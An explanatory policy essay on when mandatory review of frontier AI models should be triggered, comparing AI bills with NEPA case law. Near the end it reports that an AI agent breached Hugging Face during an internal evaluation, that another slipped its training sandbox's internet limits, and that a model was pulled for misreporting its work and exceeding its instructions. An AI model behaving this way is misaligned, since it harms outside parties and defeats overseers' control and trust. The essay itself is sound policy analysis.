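# When should mandatory review of a frontier AI model begin?

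## What is a triggering event, and which moments could serve as one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have passed or drafted rules that require someone to assess the harm such a model could do. An assessment that must come before an activity goes ahead is called a prospective review. A law that requires one must name a triggering event, the act or moment that makes the review legally due. In the US National Environmental Policy Act, for example, the triggering event is a "major federal action".

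The choice is awkward for AI because no moment in a model's history quite corresponds to the day a new drug reaches the pharmacy. A company plans a model, trains it, tests it, uses it internally, gives a few customers access, sells it to the public, and keeps changing it throughout. At the start of that sequence the reviewer has no model to examine, but by the end the company has spent its money and may have relied on the model for months. If the company has also published the model for download, nobody can take it back. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) trace weaknesses in current law to assumptions inherited from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from outside users, and that legal duties begin when a product enters the market.

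### Trigger, threshold, period and consequence

Arguments about "mandatory review" often conflate four matters that a legislator can settle separately. The coverage threshold is the size, cost or capability above which the law applies to a model or developer. The triggering event determines when a review of a covered model is due. The review period is the time the reviewer has, during which the developer may have to wait. The consequence is whether the developer need only file a report, must wait until the review period ends, or must get the reviewer's approval.

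The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), known as S. 5616, shows the four parts unusually clearly. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Its threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, for models that were either general in purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. Its trigger was the developer's move to deploy, which the bill defined as giving access to the model outside the developer's own custody. The period was 90 days, counted from the day a new Commerce Department office accepted the developer's written notice. The consequence was that an under secretary could prohibit deployment after finding chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not sufficiently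 mitigated. A law with the same threshold and trigger, but with no review period and only a requirement to publish a report, would be a transparency law.

The threshold and the trigger have to be consistent with each other. S. 5616 covered a model only if it "is accessible to users in the United States", which, read literally, excludes unreleased models. A court would probably have read the bill as covering them anyway, but the mistake shows how easily a drafter can put a condition about release in the threshold when it belongs in the trigger.

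### The laws and bills in December 2026

Several jurisdictions have binding laws on frontier models, though most require reports and published safety plans without making developers wait. Kwon and Casper give the dates for three. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and a Code of Practice published that July sets out how its signatories are to comply. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, but Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly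 independent audits.

The only federal scheme in operation is voluntary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to give agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release, and it expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The detailed framework is classified. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports that it exempts open-source models, but the evidence for this important point is thin, since the article relays an Axios report based on three unnamed sources.

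Three bills are pending in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows it in committee. It would require risk reports at deployment and outside assessment of the largest developers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, and it is now before two House committees. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* adds that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The oldest bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would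 forbid deployment by anyone who had not complied with an Energy Department evaluation programme, with a penalty of at least $1,000,000 a day for violations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

All three lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Only the FRONTIER Act is still advancing. On November 19 Trahan released a summary, but not the text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that she may advance it without Obernolte, and that it would add audits where AI systems help to build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, but in *Priorities And Prospects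 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The July version remains the best guide until new text appears.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went through two quite different definitions of a covered model before the legislature passed it.

### FLOP and compute thresholds

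Most of these definitions are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A FLOP is one such operation (strictly a "floating-point" one, on numbers with a decimal point), and the total FLOP of a training run measures how much computing the developer put into it. The usual American threshold, 10^26, is a hundred million billion billion operations. S. 5616 also defined a "covered data center" as one with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, such a centre would reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks.

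Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because capability tends to rise with it and developers can estimate it before training starts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes both advantages and the main defect, which is that compute is a proxy for capability, itself a proxy for risk. As methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so increasingly dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold.

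Drafters have tried several ways to fix compute thresholds. SB 1047, as the California Senate passed it in May 2024, also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped that clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The clause would have widened coverage over time, while the cost requirement would have narrowed it, since computing gets cheaper. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations but lets the European Commission designate models below that line. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10^26 total and reserves its heavier duties for developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending. It also lets the responsible official raise those numbers but never lower them, which is the wrong direction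 if the worry is small, efficient models. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of cyber capability instead of compute.

The choice of threshold limits the choice of trigger. A capability test cannot determine whether a model needs review before training, because there is nothing yet to test. Under a cumulative count, a model can be uncovered when its first training run begins and covered three months later, halfway through further training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, applies to a system whose operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That threshold may suit a power to switch off established products, but it would exempt every new model from a pre-release review.

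### The stages of a model's life

Developing a model starts with a plan, a budget, a body of data and a reserved cluster of chips. Next comes pre-training, a long run that adjusts the many billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output, so that it learns to predict text and often images or sound. Before the run starts, a reviewer could examine only the plan and the developer's forecasts and security. Once it is under way, a reviewer could also examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. A chip seller, cloud provider or electricity supplier may notice that a very large cluster is busy, but not necessarily what it is making.

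Post-training turns that raw predictor into something useful. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Outsiders ordinarily see none of this work. A reviewer at this stage would find a series of checkpoints whose abilities differ from week to week.

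Testing overlaps with all this but becomes most intense near the end. Staff measure dangerous capabilities and carry out red-teaming, deliberately attacking the model to find its flaws. A nearly finished model, its safeguards and a body of results are now available to examine, and the developer may invite outside evaluators or a government institute to do so. The FRONTIER Act does not count access given primarily for developing or evaluating a model as deployment. This is sensible, since otherwise arranging a review would itself require one. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, notes that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

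Internal use means real work inside the company that built the model, even if no one else ever gets access. The model may be writing the company's software, analysing user data or helping to design its successor. Kwon and Casper point out that the internal version often differs from the one customers later get. They note that companies run "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request, and grant permissions no outsider would get, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. A reviewer would therefore have a working system to examine and a record of how it behaves on the job. Employees can see all of this, but the user complaints, academic studies and press reports that follow a public release do not exist yet.

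Many developers next offer a limited preview to chosen customers or partners. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, an early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Partners can probe the model, perhaps under confidentiality terms, while the public may know it exists but have no way to check anything about it. General release opens the model to anyone with an account and to any firm whose software calls it over the internet. A reviewer who starts then can examine the finished product, with its safeguards and stated uses, but the public can already use it.

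Two further steps, fine-tuning access and the release of weights, give outsiders more than the model's answers. With fine-tuning access, customers train the model further on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The offer is public, but only the customer and, to the extent that it checks, the developer can see each customised model. A reviewer would most like to examine the range of customised models, but they do not exist when the offer opens. Releasing the weights goes further and lets anyone download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Although the release itself is public, hardly anyone can see what people do with the copies afterwards.

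Developers keep updating models after release by retraining them, giving them new tools or a longer memory, or loosening restrictions. They announce some of these changes, and customers sometimes notice others. Inside the company, where no customer needs a stable version, a model can change continuously, with no release dates to separate one version from the next.

These stages can overlap, and some may never occur. Engineers may use a checkpoint for real work while its post-training continues, and a developer can release weights on the day of general release or never. A law that uses one stage as its trigger has to define when that stage starts, and some starts are much easier to date than others.

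### Four standards for comparing the moments

Possible triggering events differ in how much people know about the model when they occur. That knowledge grows in jumps. People learn a little from smaller experiments before training, a lot when testing begins, more when staff rely on the model daily, and still more when millions of users try things the testers never thought of.

A later trigger, however, leaves fewer options open. A review can change a decision only before the irreversible commitment, the point after which nobody can recover the money, resources or choices at stake. A model's life has several such points, some more serious than others. Starting a training run commits a great deal of money, but the developer can still decline to use the result. Releasing the weights costs almost nothing and cannot be undone. Knowledge grows and options close at different moments, so a good trigger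 would fall when much is already known and few important options have closed.

Outsiders must also be able to tell when a trigger has occurred. Outsiders can see a public release, but only the company knows when internal use starts, and a regulator who is not told has no obvious way to find out. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, since "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". They make the same point about S. 2938, under which officials could demand code and weights but would first have to know which company to ask. Reporting duties, penalties and whistleblower protections can partly make up for this, but none of them lets the regulator see the event directly.

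Finally, triggers differ in how many reviews they produce, and reviewers have limited time. Few companies start training runs above 10^26 operations, so a trigger set there would rarely apply. A trigger based on updates could apply constantly, depending on how the law separates a substantial modification, a change large enough to need fresh review, from routine maintenance. If a review takes 30 days with a possible 30 more, as in the American AI Security Act, and a developer makes a qualifying change every six weeks, an extended review would still be running when the next one fell due. Lawmakers can cap the number by using a schedule instead. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both provide for summaries of the risks of internal use roughly every three months. With a schedule, nobody has to notice an event or argue about whether it counts. But a schedule alone does not guarantee that a model is assessed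 before it is used, because a developer could start using a model the day after one summary and run it for most of a quarter before the next.

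## How does NEPA decide when review must begin?

American agencies and courts have argued about the timing of advance review since the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, took effect in 1970. The Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions before making them. It binds the government rather than companies, so it applies to a private mine or power plant only when the owner needs something from a federal agency, such as a permit, a lease or funding. Most disputes concern roads, dams and coal, but a few concern new technologies whose effects nobody could yet observe.

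### From proposal to impact statement

The process starts when an agency proposes a project of its own or a private applicant asks the agency to approve one. Officials then decide whether the proposal is a "major federal action", which the Act has defined since 2023 as an action subject to "substantial Federal control and responsibility". If it is not, NEPA requires no review, however harmful the project may be.

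Officials next sort major federal actions by their likely effects into three levels of review, which *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* (Martin and Perls, 2025) describes. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that the agency has already found not to have significant effects, so staff need only check that nothing unusual about the project takes it outside the class. Where the effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a preliminary study of whether they are significant. If the agency concludes that they are not, it issues a finding of no significant impact and the process ends. If the effects are significant, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, the full study of the expected harm, the alternatives and the resources the project would use up.

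The preliminary study is lighter than a full environmental impact statement, but it can still be long. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a Ninth Circuit case about whaling, a dissenting judge noted that the draft and final assessments, the public comments and the finding of no significant impact came to 200 single-spaced pages.

NEPA does not oblige an agency to choose the least harmful option, and an agency that predicts serious damage can go ahead anyway. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on the Act, writes that NEPA "does not mandate particular results or substantive outcomes". If the study is missing, late or inadequate, opponents can sue, and a court can set the decision aside until the agency has done the work properly. NEPA can therefore make an agency wait,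 but it gives no outside reviewer a veto of the kind in S. 5616. The agency reviews its own proposal. Courts assume that it will be biased in the proposal's favour, and they rely on the written study to make officials confront the objections. Timing matters so much under NEPA because a study with no veto behind it can affect only a decision that officials have not yet made.

### The need for an actual proposal

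In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court tied the duty to prepare an impact statement to a formal proposal. Environmental groups had sued in 1973 to make the Interior Department and other agencies study coal development across the Northern Great Plains, a region of about 90,000 square miles in four states, before approving more of it. The agencies had prepared impact statements on particular mines and on a new national leasing programme, but not on the region, though they had begun three studies covering all or part of it. The appeals court took these studies as signs that officials were "contemplating" a regional plan, and devised a four-part balancing test to decide when contemplation had gone far enough to require starting a statement.

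The Supreme Court reversed. It found no regional plan and held that an agency needs a final statement only when it makes "a recommendation or report on a proposal for federal action". Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that the Act does not mention balancing factors. He also reasoned that without a plan, nobody could predict how much mining would take place, so an agency would have no definite action to analyse or compare with alternatives. Agencies still had to consider the environment while developing a proposal, but courts could not step in until the proposal existed.

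Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, dissented on this point. An agency must start a statement early to have it ready on time, and Marshall thought courts should sometimes be able to order it to start, because if courts had to wait until officials had made up their minds, officials would be tempted to use the study to justify their decision. He also complained that neither the Act nor its legislative history explains what a "proposal" is. *NEPA Off the Top*, a comment on the decision in the Environmental Law Reporter, makes a similar criticism: courts had long applied the Act to the granting of licences, even though this hardly looks like a "proposal" or a "major federal action" in ordinary English.

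Starting AI review only once there is a proposal would spare developers from reviewing every research idea, but it would also let them choose when review begins. A federal agency eventually has to publish its proposal or answer an application, whereas a company can decide on a training run privately and call the work exploratory until training starts. A law modelled on *Kleppe* would therefore have to require developers to make a formal proposal, most simply by filing a notice like the one that started the 90 days in S. 5616.

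### Irreversible commitment

An agency can also commit itself before it finishes or even starts its study. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, therefore requires agencies to prepare NEPA documents "before any irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". Judges have disagreed about when such a commitment occurs, as a case about oil leases and a later one about whales show.

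The oil case, *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), concerned the Palisades, a roadless area in Idaho and Wyoming that the government was still considering for protection as wilderness. The Forest Service approved oil and gas leases there without an impact statement. According to Conway's case summary, *Sierra Club v. Peterson*, the area covered 247,000 acres, and about 80 percent of the leases barred companies from occupying environmentally sensitive land. The other leases had weaker conditions. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, held that the Forest Service needed either an impact statement or lease conditions that ruled out disturbing the surface. A National Academies report explains that the government could delay its study until after signing a lease only if it kept complete power to "preclude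 surface disturbing activities". The government could still refuse all drilling under the strict leases. Under the others it could only influence how a company drilled, so signing the lease was the irreversible step.

The whaling case involved a promise instead of a lease. The Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales, had stopped whaling in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. In 1995 they asked federal officials to help them obtain an annual quota of up to five whales from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract promising to propose the quota and help manage the hunt. It issued a draft assessment only in August 1997, after a lawyer for two campaign groups had complained. In October it signed a second, similar contract, and four days later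 published the final assessment, which found no significant impact.

The Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that NOAA had passed the "point of commitment" when it signed the first contract. If the assessment had then found significant effects, NOAA might have had to break its promise. The majority thought it highly likely that this pressure had slanted the assessment, and it ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and start again. It stressed that an agency may explore a project, and even prefer it, before any study. NOAA erred by making a firm promise when it could have made one conditional on the result of the review.

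Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, dissenting, accepted the rule but thought the majority had misapplied it. He relied on an earlier oil-lease case, *Conner v. Burford*, in which the court had asked whether companies could start drilling under the lease or still needed another approval. The Makah could not hunt whales until the whaling commission had granted a quota and a further regulatory process was complete. Kleinfeld also saw nothing wrong with the assessment itself. He warned that if courts punished agencies for recording a preference, officials would keep their preferences out of the files.

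The judges disagreed about when an agency's commitment becomes irreversible. Kleinfeld's test, like the one in *Peterson*, was whether the agency had given up its legal power to refuse. The *Metcalf* majority said that NOAA had given up that power, but much of its reasoning concerned the pressure on officials to keep their word. Kleinfeld's test is easier to apply, because a judge can rely on the documents, though the majority's reasoning probably better describes how organisations make decisions.

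The two versions give quite different dates for AI. If only the power to refuse matters, training and internal use are not irreversible commitments as long as a regulator can still forbid release, but publishing the weights clearly is. If pressure also matters, a developer that has promised customers a launch date may be committed months earlier. *Metcalf* is a limited precedent for the second view, because the majority confined its holding to unusual facts and a signed contract, and did not say that spending money would have been enough. Lawmakers could still require developers to make launch contracts conditional on the review, which is the solution that NOAA missed.

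Both versions tie review to the loss of options and assume that harm comes later. That assumption is a bigger problem for AI than for oil. In the Palisades, no one could damage the land before someone had a lease. But an unreleased model can do harm while every option for its release is still open, as the breach of Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI evaluation showed.

### The breeder reactor and the four factors

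The central issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973) was the effect of heavy spending on a new technology. The Atomic Energy Commission was developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, which generates electricity while turning a common form of uranium, useless as reactor fuel, into plutonium that other reactors can burn. The Commission had built experimental breeders in the 1950s. By 1968 it had a ten-volume plan to create the technology and an industry ready to sell it, and in 1971 President Nixon committed the country to demonstrating the reactor by 1980. Funding rose from $90.3 million in fiscal 1971 to $130 million the next year, and the Commission expected future spending to exceed $2 billion. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) compares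 the programme's projected cost with federal spending on developing all other energy sources combined.

The Commission accepted that each major test facility and demonstration plant needed an impact statement, and it had already completed two. The Scientists' Institute, a group that collects and publishes information on scientific issues, wanted one for the whole programme. The Commission sometimes argued that NEPA applied only to particular facilities. At other times it conceded that a programme statement would be due one day, but said that writing one now would mean looking "into the crystal ball". The district judge agreed that it was too early, though the question troubled him. He told the Institute's lawyer that nobody needed a statement at the stage of E = mc², and that one would surely be needed long before a thousand breeder plants existed, but he could not say where between those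 points the duty began.

The appeals court reversed his decision. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that developing a technology affects the environment much as granting a construction permit does, because no one can build the plants without it. Investment also creates pressure to use the result. Once the government has paid for the research, that money no longer counts as a cost of going ahead, and the balance shifts towards building. A statement written when the technology was ready for sale would be accurate but too late to influence anyone, while one written in the early stages of research would be guesswork. To find a point between these, Wright proposed weighing four factors:

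1. how likely the technology is to become commercially feasible, and how soon;
2. how much meaningful information is available about its effects, and about the alternatives and theirs;
3. how far development is making irretrievable commitments and closing off options;
4. how severe the environmental effects will be if the technology succeeds.

He found that all four called for an immediate statement on the breeder. They transfer to a frontier training programme with varying success.

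As evidence of commercial feasibility, Wright cited the scale of the funding, the 1980 target and the Commission's own confidence, and he did not regard ten years as remote. A frontier developer has usually sold the previous model already and hopes to sell the next within months. The factor separated a serious reactor programme from speculative physics, but nearly every large training run by an established developer would meet it, including harmless ones, so it would do little to identify which runs need review.

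The Commission had a weak case on information because its own documents contained estimates of the radioactive waste one plant would produce in a year and the number of plants expected through 2000, from which anyone could work out a total. The Commission had also used a cost-benefit analysis that ran past 2000 and left out environmental costs to win funds from Congress. Wright thought that similar forecasts were good enough for NEPA. A regulator could make a similar argument to an AI company that shows investors projections for its next model, but the comparison is weakest on this factor because AI has no equivalent of waste per plant to multiply. Developers can use small experiments to predict general improvement more reliably than they can predict a particular dangerous skill, and before training they have not yet built many of the safeguards on which the risk depends. This factor favours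 waiting for test results.

The irretrievable commitments in the breeder programme exceeded $100 million a year, and the Commission admitted that the spending had slowed work on other technologies, including rival breeder designs. The money for a training run is equally hard to recover. The breeder money, however, came from a single public budget, so spending it narrowed the whole country's choice of future energy sources. A private training run mainly narrows one company's choices while its rivals pursue their own plans, and the company can still shelve the model. Wright's argument about pressure still applies, since a developer that has spent $100 million on a model will be reluctant to shelve it, but pressure is a weaker reason for early review than the loss of an option.

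As for severity, the Commission itself expected about 600,000 cubic feet of high-level radioactive waste by 2000, which would be dangerous for hundreds of years. It accepted that the hazard existed but disputed when to study it. With AI, the severity itself is often disputed, and it varies from one model to the next. A legislator who wants to use this factor before training has to assume how severe a model's risks will be, and a coverage threshold such as 10^26 operations is a crude way to do that.

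The four factors do not give a single date for AI, because they concern different subjects, some of which can be studied before a training run starts and others only after it. The pace of AI development is another difficulty. Breeder reactors took decades to develop, so a year spent on a study was a small delay. NEPA now allows two years for an impact statement, and a frontier developer may produce several models in that time.

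One of Wright's procedural suggestions may be more useful for AI than the factors. He wanted agencies with long research programmes to consider at regular intervals, perhaps every year, whether a statement was due, and to give written reasons whenever they decided it was not. A court could then check those reasons against the record. An AI law could impose the same duty at shorter intervals, much as SB 53 provides for regular summaries of the risks of internal use.

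The ruling did not stop the breeder programme. The Institute had not asked for an injunction, and the court ordered only a declaration that an impact statement was due. The four factors are not settled law, because the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an almost identical test in *Kleppe* three years later. The cases differ, though, because the breeder programme had a budget and a timetable, while no one had adopted a regional coal plan in *Kleppe*. Wright's holding that a real development programme can need its own statement is therefore more secure than his method for deciding when that statement is due. He also treated the Commission's annual budget request as a "proposal for legislation", but the Supreme Court held in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979) that such requests need no impact statement.

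Wright dealt with another new technology in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), also in the D.C. Circuit. University of California scientists wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria from which they had removed a gene that helps frost form. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism outdoors. The experiment needed approval under National Institutes of Health guidelines, and the agency approved it without an adequate environmental assessment. The court upheld an injunction against the experiment, largely because the agency had paid too little attention to how the bacteria might spread. It lifted a broader ban on approving other releases.

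In *Heckler*, the approval of a release triggered review, and the court did not require a study of the laboratory work that had produced the bacteria. Publishing a model's weights is fairly similar to releasing bacteria, since copies of either can spread until they can't be recalled. The case is a poor guide to internal use, however, because a laboratory can keep bacteria in a sealed container, whereas a model used inside a company may have internet access and permission to change code.

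### The law since 2023

Congress amended NEPA through the Fiscal Responsibility Act, signed on June 3, 2023. The amendments wrote the levels of review into the statute, added the current definition of a major federal action and excluded some projects with little federal money or involvement. They also set deadlines of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement. Before the amendments, impact statements had to describe irreversible commitments of "resources", but now they need to cover only "Federal resources". An AI law that copied the new wording would not cover a private company's spending on a training run.

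The Council on Environmental Quality issued the central NEPA regulations in 1978 under an executive order from President Carter. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. The next month, the Council withdrew the regulations through an interim rule, which it made final in January 2026. It reasoned that without Carter's order it had no authority to bind other agencies. It received about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them form letters, and changed nothing in response.

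The withdrawal affects timing because much of the instruction to start early was in the regulations. They directed agencies to begin "at the earliest possible time" and, for their own projects, to have a statement ready when deciding whether to go ahead at all. The Ninth Circuit presented its test of irreversible commitment as an interpretation of those regulations, so the test's future is less certain. *Kleppe* is unaffected because it rests on the words of the Act.

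Agencies now rely on their own procedures, and several have followed a template the Council circulated in April 2025. Martin and Perls found that the Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior were replacing large parts of their regulations with guidance that the agencies say lacks the force of law. The Energy Department can amend its procedures at any time and depart from them in a particular case. The template also makes publishing a draft impact statement optional. Agencies previously had to publish one, so outsiders may now learn less before a decision is made.

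The trigger has narrowed over the same period. As Martin and Perls show, the 1978 regulations covered actions "potentially" subject to federal control. The 2020 version required actual control, and the 2024 version required substantial control. The template treats "major" and "federal action" as separate tests, both of which a project must meet, and encourages each agency to set a dollar amount below which it will presume a project is not major. Two agencies could therefore treat similar projects differently. Since the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision in May 2025, courts have had to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable NEPA judgments. Congress has kept the phrase "major federal action" since 1970, but officials have repeatedly changed what it covers. They could do the same with "deployment" or "internal use" if an AI law left the definition to agency guidance.

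## Should review come before a large training run?

Before training is about the earliest point at which a law could require review, because until then a developer has only changing ideas and budgets. The developer would forecast how much computing the planned run will use. If the forecast meets the coverage threshold, the developer would send the regulator a notice and a plan, which might cover security, testing and the results that would make it stop training. Depending on the law, the developer could then start at once, or would have to wait until the review period ends or the regulator approves the run.

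This trigger gives a reviewer a say in how the training itself is done, which later triggers cannot.

### Forecasting the run

Developers can forecast the computing needed for pre-training fairly accurately with a standard approximation:

C = 6ND

C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights, which gives the 6 in the formula. N includes only active parameters because many models use only part of the network for each token.

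Take a model with 10^12 active parameters. It reaches the usual American threshold of 10^26 FLOP when

D = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens.

Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, for a total of 4 × 10^19. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. These inputs are illustrative, but a real developer has to choose figures of this kind before it starts, because it must reserve the chips and assemble the data. A regulator could check the forecast against the size of the cluster and the time booked on it.

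Forecasts are less reliable close to the threshold. With 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the same model would need 9 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would not have to give notice. If the developer decided halfway through to add another 2 × 10^12 tokens, the run would exceed the threshold. A law could deal with this by requiring notice as soon as the developer expects to exceed the threshold, or by setting the threshold for notice somewhat below the one for full review. Developers could also split or relabel runs to stay under the notice threshold.

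The formula works badly for reinforcement learning. The model generates its own attempts at each task, so the number of tokens depends on how long the attempts turn out to be, and the formula leaves out the computing needed to generate them. A developer may also extend the run for as long as the model keeps improving. A forecast made before pre-training may therefore be a poor estimate of how much reinforcement learning will follow.

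### What a reviewer could examine beforehand

The obvious objection to review before a large training run is that the model doesn't exist yet. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes frontier models as having capabilities that people cannot easily predict before development and may not know right after it. The information factor in the 1973 breeder reactor case would also favour waiting.

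The objection applies much more to the model than to the run. The computing cluster exists before training starts, so a reviewer can inspect who has access to it, how well the developer protects the weights against theft, whether the machines can reach the internet and how quickly staff can shut everything down. The developer also has a plan for what training data to use and any dangerous material to remove. It can also write down which test results would make it halt training and who would decide. These rules are more useful if the developer writes them before training, because a company with a half-finished model and a launch date will be tempted to relax them.

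General performance is also partly predictable. Developers track it with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over the whole text. To predict the loss of a large run, they train several small models, fit a curve such as L = L₀ + aC^(−b) to the results, and extend it to the larger run. C is the amount of computing used in training. L₀ is the loss that no amount of computing could remove, and nobody knows its value.

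It is hard to infer particular abilities from loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and proposed a shared measure based on them. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 percent and GPT-4 gave it 40 percent. That small improvement came with an ability to reason productively in written steps, which led to today's reasoning models. In models with a loss below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

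Pachocki stressed that these abilities were not obvious in advance. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A reviewer could therefore learn from a loss forecast that a run will go beyond any earlier model, but not what the model will be able to do. That is still a reason to look closely at the run, though the reviewer couldn't use the forecast to decide whether the finished model will be safe.

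Loss also doesn't capture much of the improvement made after pre-training. Mint's *Explained*, citing weaknesses Pachocki himself listed, notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its loss. Developers also use different test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and the much later GPT-5.2 scored close together, so most of the improvement between them must have come after pre-training, and a regulator who relied on a loss forecast would have missed it.

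A model's behaviour may be even harder to forecast than its abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to exceed its instructions. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hopes to build later models from the same base with further reinforcement learning. OpenAI evidently thinks that one base model can lead to both acceptable and unacceptable products. If so, a review before pre-training could not predict which would result.

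### Risks that arise during training

Events in 2026 suggested that training itself can be dangerous, which makes it harder to argue from these gaps that review should wait until the model is finished. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It did so after the breach of Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

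In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training, this time on its most capable models.

On November 30 that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, which interrupted training already under way, this delay shows that a leading developer can postpone a run before it begins.

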